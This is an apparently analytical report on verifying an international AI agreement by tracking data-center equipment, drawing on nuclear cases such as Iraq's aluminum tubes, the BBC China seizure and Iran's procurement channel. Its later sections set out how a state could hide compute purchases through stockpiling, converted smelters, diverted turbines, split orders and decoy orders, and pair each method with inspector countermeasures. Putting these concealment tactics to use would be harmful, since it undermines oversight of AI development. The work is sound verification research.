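US intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear weapons program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and was much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

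Inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear program because Iraq had lost a war, and even then they uncovered it only gradually. In the early summer of 1991, the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to part of the program. A fuller account came only in 1995, when Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected and inspectors obtained a large number of documents.

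At least some of the people who sold parts or advice to Iraq must have known what they were for, but nobody put together what they knew in time. The IAEA was poorly placed to do so because, as Baker explains, its inspections then concentrated on the nuclear facilities that governments had declared. An AI inspectorate that counted equipment only at declared data centers would likewise miss equipment at undeclared ones.

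The failure led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Countries can add an Additional Protocol to their basic agreement with the IAEA. Those that do also report their production and exports of specialized equipment, and they let inspectors visit many more places and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material.

### Centrifuge parts on the BBC China

The best-known success involved Libya, which was buying an entire enrichment plant from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes an order for 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia machined many of the parts, which the network shipped through Dubai.

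US intelligence agencies had penetrated the network and knew by 2000 that it was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. In October 2003, according to Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, US and British agents learned that a ship would be carrying parts from a Persian Gulf state. German officials contacted the owner of the BBC China, and a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port. Investigators in Taranto, Italy, removed five containers holding several thousand components.

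The sample was probably less than 1 percent of the parts for the plant, but it was enough because US and European officials could think of few uses for such sophisticated components other than enrichment. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the factory told reporters its engineers lacked the expertise to know what they were making and that it would have no reason to refuse a similar order. Malaysian authorities accepted that the parts might have had medical or petrochemical uses. So only a specialist could recognize that the parts were highly specific to enrichment.

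The operation also missed a good deal. This was the factory's fourth shipment, and the search teams overlooked a container of centrifuge components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report quoted by Dawn. Tarvainen writes that the IAEA had noticed weak signs of Libya's program beforehand but was unsure whether they were important. Years later, the IAEA established that Libya had begun dealing with the network about a decade earlier than it had admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

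The Mail & Guardian reported that some diplomats and analysts believed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had told the CIA about the shipment himself, as a gesture of goodwill during negotiations. The usual account of the tip-off is more convincing because intelligence agencies had long since penetrated Khan's network. In both accounts, the crucial information came from people inside the deal, not from trade statistics.

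Libya renounced its program in December 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure encouraged that decision and led police to a site near Johannesburg, where they found a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges.

US analysts overestimated what Libya could do with its purchases. They thought it could produce enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, but Libya was struggling to make the parts work together. The same mistake is less likely with data-center equipment, because a commercial chiller or switch works when it arrives and thousands of engineers know how to install one.

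### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. Most of the agencies misjudged what the tubes were for.

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), it did so partly because such a large order suggested a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. US Department of Energy experts thought the tubes were more likely for 81-millimeter artillery rockets, and the IAEA agreed.

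The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was strong. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions in its rockets. At least 14 other countries made rockets from the alloy. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well in centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country with a secret program had ever operated. The quantity was easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets, which armies fire by the thousand.

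All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts gave that fact too much weight. They considered how well the order fitted a secret program but neglected how well it fitted an innocent buyer. In September 2002, the CIA turned down a suggestion from one of its officers to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story.

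The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. This was partly because Iraq was also looking for magnets and balancing machines, which a centrifuge plant needs, and together these ambiguous purchases looked like a pattern. But the magnets and machines were dual-use goods too, and the magnets were probably for missiles.

After inspections resumed in the fall of 2002, the IAEA again concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and investigators then found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons program after 1991. They also found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality rocket tubes from its own factories while demanding very precise ones from abroad. They attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.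 Innocent buyers can behave strangely, and an inspector who expects to find a hidden data center could easily mistake a utility's odd transformer order for proof of one.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the country an official way to buy sensitive goods. King's College London's *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel* explains that this was meant to keep Iran from diverting nuclear and dual-use goods to a secret program or building up an excessive stock.

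A country that wanted to allow a sale submitted a proposal to the UN Security Council. According to the EEAS's *Information on the Procurement Channel*, the Council passed it to a working group of the states in the deal, including Iran, and made the final decision after receiving the group's recommendation. VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* reports that reviews took 42 to 58 days and averaged 47 in the early period.

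Officials had expected a flood of requests. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* counts only 37 by June 2018, two and a half years after the deal took effect:

| Outcome by June 2018 | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Approved | 24 |
| Withdrawn | 7 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Still under review | 3 |

Few countries took part. Three states submitted 13 of the proposals in a single reporting period (UN Security Council, 2018). Another UN Security Council report, apparently the next one, lists five more from one state, for a total of 42. Proposals dwindled after the United States left the deal in May 2018. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) describes a working group that had met 99 times but had no proposals to review in the previous six months.

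The small number of requests does not show that Iran was buying little. Banks were reluctant to finance any trade with Iran, and some goods arrived without approval. The Washington Institute mentions carbon fiber and 50 tons of aluminum alloys that the United States said should have gone through the channel. UN officials did not determine whether the goods met the technical criteria. The channel is therefore a useful model for approving purchases, but its record is little evidence of whether it could detect secret ones.

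A channel has a great advantage over ordinary trade monitoring because buying a listed item without approval breaks the agreement, so inspectors don't have to prove what the item was for. A similar rule for coolant distribution units would spare inspectors an argument like the one over the tubes, if the agreement defined the units precisely.

A channel for AI equipment would have a much larger workload, however. Iran's channel received about 15 proposals a year in its busiest period. If each of the 140 large data centers that Sightline Climate expected for 2026 needed ten approvals, the AI channel would receive 1,400 proposals, nearly a hundred times as many. A 47-day review would hardly delay a transformer that takes 128 weeks to arrive, but it could hold up equipment that suppliers have in stock.

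### Which data-center goods resemble nuclear ones?

Judged by specificity and number of suppliers, some data-center equipment comes close to the nuclear case and some is far from it.

| Item | Other lawful uses | Suppliers | Nearest nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Few outside accelerators | Three make nearly all of it | Uranium, which inspectors account for from one declared site to the next |
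| Coolant distribution units in bulk | Supercomputers, some cryptocurrency mines | Many, with more entering | Centrifuge parts, which a general machine shop can make |
| Fast switches and transceivers | Ordinary clouds, telecom networks | Few for key parts, many for transceivers | Carbon fiber, which analysts check case by case |
| Large transformers | Utilities, factories, mines | Relatively few | Iraq's aluminum tubes |
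| Diesel generators and chillers | Almost any large building | Many | The barite that Syria bought, which looked suspicious only because of conflicting paperwork |

High-bandwidth memory is the closest match to the nuclear case and, judged by number of suppliers alone, is easier to track than centrifuge parts. Khan's network could get parts made by a factory that had good machine tools but didn't know what it was making. A government could have coolant distribution units built the same way, but not advanced memory. An unexplained order for a large transformer is more like the order for the tubes, even though few companies make large transformers.

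A country with no declared enrichment program has almost no lawful reason to buy a centrifuge rotor, so one order is enough to justify an investigation. Under an agreement that still allows some AI data centers, one order for even the most specific data-center goods, such as memory or liquid-cooling equipment, would not be enough. If the agreement allowed a country no new AI data centers, such an order would be much more like an order for a rotor.

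Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work after the equipment is removed, but chips leave no similar residue in an empty computer hall to show which ones ran there.

### What Baker concludes, and the problem of speed

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI agreements. The strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted under them. But weaker systems failed repeatedly, and there have been too few known attempts to show how the strong systems would fare against a more careful violator. Baker's optimism is about verification built around advanced chips, with methods that protect chip users' secrets, so it may not apply to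 tracking transformers or pumps.

Concealment may also improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them. When AI speeds up the weapons-building technologies while detection improves only in occasional steps, observers become less certain of what they can detect. This result depends on the assumed growth rates, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

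A more immediate objection to the nuclear comparison is that a data center takes much less time to build than an enrichment program. In the 1990s, US agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon. A 26-week recognition delay uses up 7 to 10 percent of that time, but a quarter of the two years that a large data center can take. In the Libyan case, more than two and a half years passed between the first intelligence about the shipments and the seizure. The agencies may have waited deliberately to learn more about Khan's network, but a hidden data center could be finished and running in that time, even if its builder had to wait for a new transformer.

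Late discovery would still have some value if it came during a training run, because a run takes weeks or months and inspectors could interrupt it. It would have much less value after the run, since the owner could copy the finished model and move it elsewhere.

Baker recommends setting up a limited verification system early, with legal powers that governments can expand when they have the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones in roughly this way. But the IAEA received its broader powers only after inspectors had missed Iraq's program, and it had time to use them because Iraq had not yet built a weapon. An AI inspectorate might not have time to gain new powers after missing a program, so it would need the right to question suppliers and visit undeclared sites from the day the agreement took effect.

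## How could a state hide its purchases?

A government could buy equipment years before inspections begin, and inspectors would have trouble tracking it even with full powers from the first day. It could also take over a site that already has a large power supply, or order equipment for a lawful project and then move it elsewhere. No AI agreement exists yet, but export-control evasion and ordinary data-center construction provide close parallels.

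### The memory rush before December 2024

China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show how much a country can buy when it expects a restriction. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and smaller companies had been buying more HBM since early that year (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). One of their sources said about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024 had come from China.

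The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. They put Samsung's total direct shipments at 11.4 million stacks and shipments from all suppliers at 13 million.

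Thirteen million stacks would supply 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips if every package worked. At the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, they would supply 1.3 million chips, enough for about ten reference facilities. In December, Samsung would have shipped enough memory for one reference facility about every five days.

The December figure of 7 million stacks is surprisingly high. By the earlier estimate, the world will use about 7.6 million stacks in an average month of 2026, so Samsung is unlikely to have made 7 million in one month of 2024. Most would have had to come from inventory. That is plausible, because Patel and colleagues say Samsung had failed to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, but the estimate could also be too high. Epoch AI uses the same total of 13 million, but it probably didn't count the stacks independently.

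Huawei also stockpiled processors. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the number that Huawei's stock of memory could supply. An inspector who had learned of either stock could have roughly estimated the size of the other.

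The two stocks let Huawei ship an estimated 805,000 chips in 2025, when Chinese factories could make very little HBM. At 16 gigabytes per stack and the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, the HBM would have cost about $3 billion. Most of it was HBM2E, which was already two generations old in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the 16-gigabyte stacks don't fit Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which needs 24-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining HBM in the older 910C in 2026.

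The stockpiling depended little on secrecy. Reporters described it four months before the rule appeared, although Yang and colleagues wrote that its volume was hard to estimate. Monthly shipment reports from the three manufacturers would have revealed the volume but would not have stopped the sales, which were still legal.

A treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than an export rule takes to write, so governments would have more time to stockpile equipment before it took effect. Negotiators could limit this stockpiling by requiring declarations of all equipment delivered since a date before the talks became public. Supplier countries would also have to start reporting on the same day. Patel and colleagues say that when the United States restricts chipmaking tools, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to order years' worth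 of equipment in the meantime. The memory maker CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on a US blacklist, but it was not added. Even failed negotiations could therefore leave a country with a large stock.

### What keeps well in a warehouse?

This table gives rough engineering judgments. Actual storage life depends on the model and the conditions.

| Item | How well it keeps | What limits its later use |
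|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Decades, if the owner keeps moisture out and tests it before use | Its voltages and impedance must suit the site |
| Switchgear | Many years in a dry, heated store | Little, if the ratings are common |
| Gas turbine or engine | Years, with dry air, fresh seals and occasional turning | Fuel supply; access to parts and software |
| Diesel generator | Years, if someone runs it regularly and changes the fluids | Little |
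| Chiller or coolant distribution unit | Years, with checks for leaks and worn seals | Flow rates and connectors must suit the racks |
| Batteries | A few years at most before they lose much of their capacity | Little |
| Switches and transceivers | Many years | Newer chips may need faster links |
| High-bandwidth memory | Years in sealed, dry packaging | It must fit the design of the chip |

Transformers are the obvious equipment to store. POWER reports that about 40 million US distribution transformers, more than half of the total, are still working past their expected service life. A large unit stored for five years would still have most of its service life left. At the price assumed earlier, holding three of them would cost only $1.5 million a year in interest at 5 percent.

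A builder with transformers already in storage also no longer has to make the purchase that would have given inspectors the most warning, and it can order most of the other equipment late. A government's stockpile might look like ordinary caution, because POWER says that utilities already treat buying transformers and switchgear early as a competitive advantage.

The main countermeasure is an opening inventory, a list of what each country owns when the agreement begins. A false opening inventory makes every later material balance look right. Suppose a country has 403 large transformers but declares 400, leaving three in a military warehouse. During the year suppliers deliver 60 and operators scrap 10, so inspectors expect 450 and find 450. The three hidden transformers are missing from both the opening and closing counts, so they create no gap between the expected and actual totals, that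 year or later.

Manufacturers' records can expose a state's false declaration of its transformers. Inspectors could ask for ten years of delivery records and factory test logs, then look for each transformer listed. This should work quite well if the state imported its transformers, but it is unconvincing if the state makes its own and controls the records.

### Converting a smelter, a mine or a power plant

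An abandoned industrial site may already have the large power connection that a data center would otherwise wait years for. The data-center developer TeraWulf is converting an aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, that closed in 2022. The smelter's connection can deliver 482 MW, more than three times what the reference facility draws.

Century Aluminum completed the sale of the smelter to TeraWulf on February 2, 2026 (Boling, *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans*, 2026). TeraWulf plans to start operating in the second half of 2027 and reach the full 401 MW of computing load by early 2028. On this schedule, the first computers will run 17 to 23 months after the sale. The largest new sites also take under two years to build, so converting the smelter saves time mainly by avoiding the wait for power. New overhead lines can take years (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic inks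 $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf*, 2026).

Reusing a site still leaves most of the purchases to be made. TeraWulf estimates that the buildings and permanent equipment will cost $3.5 to $4 billion, and that its tenant, the AI company Anthropic, will spend about $10 billion more on servers and related hardware. TeraWulf's share comes to $9.5 to $10 million per megawatt of computing capacity, while Epoch AI's cost model implies about $12 million for the reference facility ($1.8 billion for 150 MW). Even if reusing the site explained the whole difference, it would save only about a fifth of the non-computing cost.

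A builder at a former smelter might not need new large transformers, depending on what the smelter left behind and which upgrades the utility requires. The builder would still need dozens of small transformers, medium-voltage switchgear, cooling equipment and all of the networking equipment. The smelter's power equipment is of limited use because much of it converts electricity to direct current for the cells that produce the metal.

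A state could buy less new equipment by converting a cryptocurrency mine. The mine already has a power supply, including transformers, so the remaining equipment purchases are mostly for cooling and networking. If the site has a working power plant, the builder could also avoid buying generators. The mine's buildings rarely suit dense AI racks, however. At Lake Mariner in New York, TeraWulf mined bitcoin beside a retired coal plant and later put up new buildings there for AI customers. Converting a warehouse, as xAI did in Memphis, reuses the building but requires a new power supply.

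The Hawesville project has a long public record. The Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve the electricity agreement before it can take effect. Its staff and the state attorney general sent two rounds of questions, which the companies answered under oath. Taxes would also show roughly how much electricity the site uses. TeraWulf expects a 3 percent school tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual bill of about $233 million. A government hiding a site could keep all of this secret, but the grid operator would still know where the power was going.

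An agreement could require a register of every grid connection above, say, 20 MW, including idle ones. Inspectors would check who controlled each connection and whether its electricity use matched what the site claimed to do. There should be few enough disused connections large enough for 150 MW that inspectors could visit them all. A state could still avoid the register by running a private line from its own power station, so inspectors would also need records of power generation.

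A smelter that still makes some aluminum would be better cover. It uses power steadily day and night, much as a training site does. But making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so if 150 MW went to computers, the smelter would make about 94,000 tons less each year than its electricity use implied. Inspectors could look for this shortfall in sales of the metal and deliveries of alumina, the raw material. This test is more convincing than checking the electricity bill alone, because the government would have to falsify several physical flows consistently.

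A state could avoid buying chillers and cooling towers by putting the site under water, but it would have to make much rarer purchases. Building the capsules takes skills similar to those for building submarine pressure hulls, and Teague and colleagues report that 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. They also count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. Microsoft's largest test capsule drew 240 kW, so a 150 MW site would need 625 of them. Denser capsules would reduce the number, but the order would still be very unusual for a shipyard. Teague and colleagues consider underground or industrially disguised sites more likely.

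### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

A builder can order equipment openly and then move it after delivery. In 2015 the Russian state-owned company Technopromexport bought four gas turbines from a Siemens joint venture in St. Petersburg. The stated destination was a power plant at Taman in southern Russia. EU sanctions prohibited supplying such equipment to Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014.

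Taman lies across a strait from Crimea, so most of the delivery route would have looked normal. In July 2017, after press reports that turbines had arrived in Crimea, Siemens confirmed that all four were there. Technopromexport said it had bought them on the secondary market and had Russian companies modernize them. Siemens sued in Moscow and lost, and the EU sanctioned people and companies involved. The turbines went into two new power plants, which began operating in 2018. Any one of the four could have powered the reference facility.

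The buyer got modern turbines that it could not have ordered for their real destination. But it lost the manufacturer's normal support, had to pay other engineers to adapt the turbines, and exposed Russian companies to sanctions. The clearest sign of the diversion was that no power plant at Taman was ready for the turbines.

A visit to the declared site would have shown this. Manufacturers could also refuse to ship until their own engineers had seen finished foundations, then check the serial numbers after installation. Later service records would help with turbines, since many send operating data to the maker. They would help less with transformers, which any competent electrical contractor can maintain.

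However, outsiders found the Crimean turbines more than a year before the plants were fully running, and the plants opened anyway. The contract and written assurances did not prevent this once the turbines were in territory the buyer's government controlled. Checks after delivery are most convincing when the supplier can withhold something the buyer still needs, such as the rest of the order.

### How diverted AI servers came to light

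Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged chip diversions to China that Epoch AI counted. In one, Megaspeed imported more processors than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI values the missing chips at 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were new models. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company.

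Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the front company could not store or use the quantities of equipment it was buying, and that most of the servers went to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were involved. At the reference facility's 1.5 kW per chip, they would need 120 MW, and a real data-center operator could have shown the seller an electricity contract and a substation. Records of transformers and cooling equipment can therefore expose a false order for chips, just as chip records can expose a false order for that equipment.

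Inspections sometimes failed. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to confirm proper installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted, so the visit apparently did not stop the deal. A check on installation day shows only where the equipment is that day. Inspectors would need to return without notice, or attach seals and devices that reveal when someone has moved a machine.

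Much of the other evidence came from journalists who talked to sellers. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. These sellers were fairly easy to find because they wanted customers, and selling restricted chips is not illegal in China. A government buying for its own hidden site would have no reason to advertise, so this kind of evidence would mostly be missing.

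Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It also notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Those discoveries improve the final count, but they come too late to help an inspector prevent a site from opening. The detection rate for a careful government could well be lower than a quarter, and nobody has measured the rate for transformers or chillers.

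Smugglers can also disguise a component as part of another product. Patel and colleagues allege that after the 2024 controls, two distributors supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The distributors' revenue returned to normal after Patel and colleagues exposed the trade, so they believe it stopped. But Epoch AI later treated unusually high revenue at the same two companies as a possible sign of smuggling in 2026. Inspectors can use monthly accounts to decide which company to question, but they would get much better evidence by opening the packages.

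### Split orders and second-hand equipment

A builder who needs 60 diesel generators could buy five from each of 12 dealers. No single order would look unusual, and the extra cost would be mainly the dealers' margins and some paperwork. But each additional dealer might become suspicious and report the sale. If each of the 12 has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 22 percent.

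If a state splits its purchases among several buyers, reporting rules can counter this by adding up purchases by delivery address and by the buyer's ultimate owner. The state could respond by sending each shipment to a different warehouse. Inspectors could then trace generators by their serial numbers and by the heavy trucks that carry them. None of these measures is convincing for transceivers, which fit in ordinary parcels.

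If a state buys equipment second-hand, the purchase does not appear in the manufacturer's order book. A closed steelworks may have suitable transformers, and a bankrupt data-center developer may have unused generators. The builder will be less sure of the equipment's condition and may have to design the site around its voltage. The sale can still leave traces in the dealer's accounts, the dismantling work and the transport permits for heavy loads.

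Inspectors would need owners to report every large machine they sold or scrapped. The weak point is scrapping, because an operator can report ten old transformers as scrap, destroy only seven and send the other three to a hidden site, and the records will still balance. Inspectors could watch the dismantling or ask for the serial plates and proof that someone cut up the core. This is practical for a few hundred large transformers a year, but not for every used chiller.

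### Surplus orders and decoys

Over-ordering for declared sites may be harder to notice than buying through dealers. Suppose a country has 20 declared data centers of 300 MW each. On the earlier assumptions, each needs about 178 coolant distribution units and 18 spares. A hidden reference facility needs 89 units, so each declared site would have to order four or five extra. No supplier would find it suspicious if a site ordered at most 201 units instead of 196.

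The surplus equipment still has to leave the declared sites. Inspectors could count the installed units, seal the spares and return at irregular intervals to count both again. This is one of the more convincing countermeasures, provided that inspectors may enter storage yards as well as computer halls. Manufacturers would also have to report serial numbers independently, because otherwise an operator could show inspectors only the equipment it wanted counted.

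A government could also place decoy orders, buying equipment in a suspicious way for lawful projects. None of the cases above involved decoys, so how well they would work is speculative. In the earlier illustration, inspectors who followed up orders with three warning signals visited about nine buyers for each hidden site. Twenty decoys would raise that to about 29 and reduce the chance that any one flagged order was for the hidden site from 11 percent to about 3 percent.

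If each decoy were three large transformers at $10 million apiece, 20 decoys would cost $600 million. That is more than a tenth of the cost of the reference facility, though the government could use the transformers elsewhere or sell them. The decoys would also involve real orders and addresses, and the same government would be giving a growing number of odd explanations for them.

Inspectors could rule out many decoys with a satellite image or a call to the local grid operator before sending anyone. They could also treat repeated false leads as a reason to examine the country more closely. Neither response would help much under a treaty that allowed only a few inspections a year, because the government could wait until inspectors had used them up and then start installing the real equipment.
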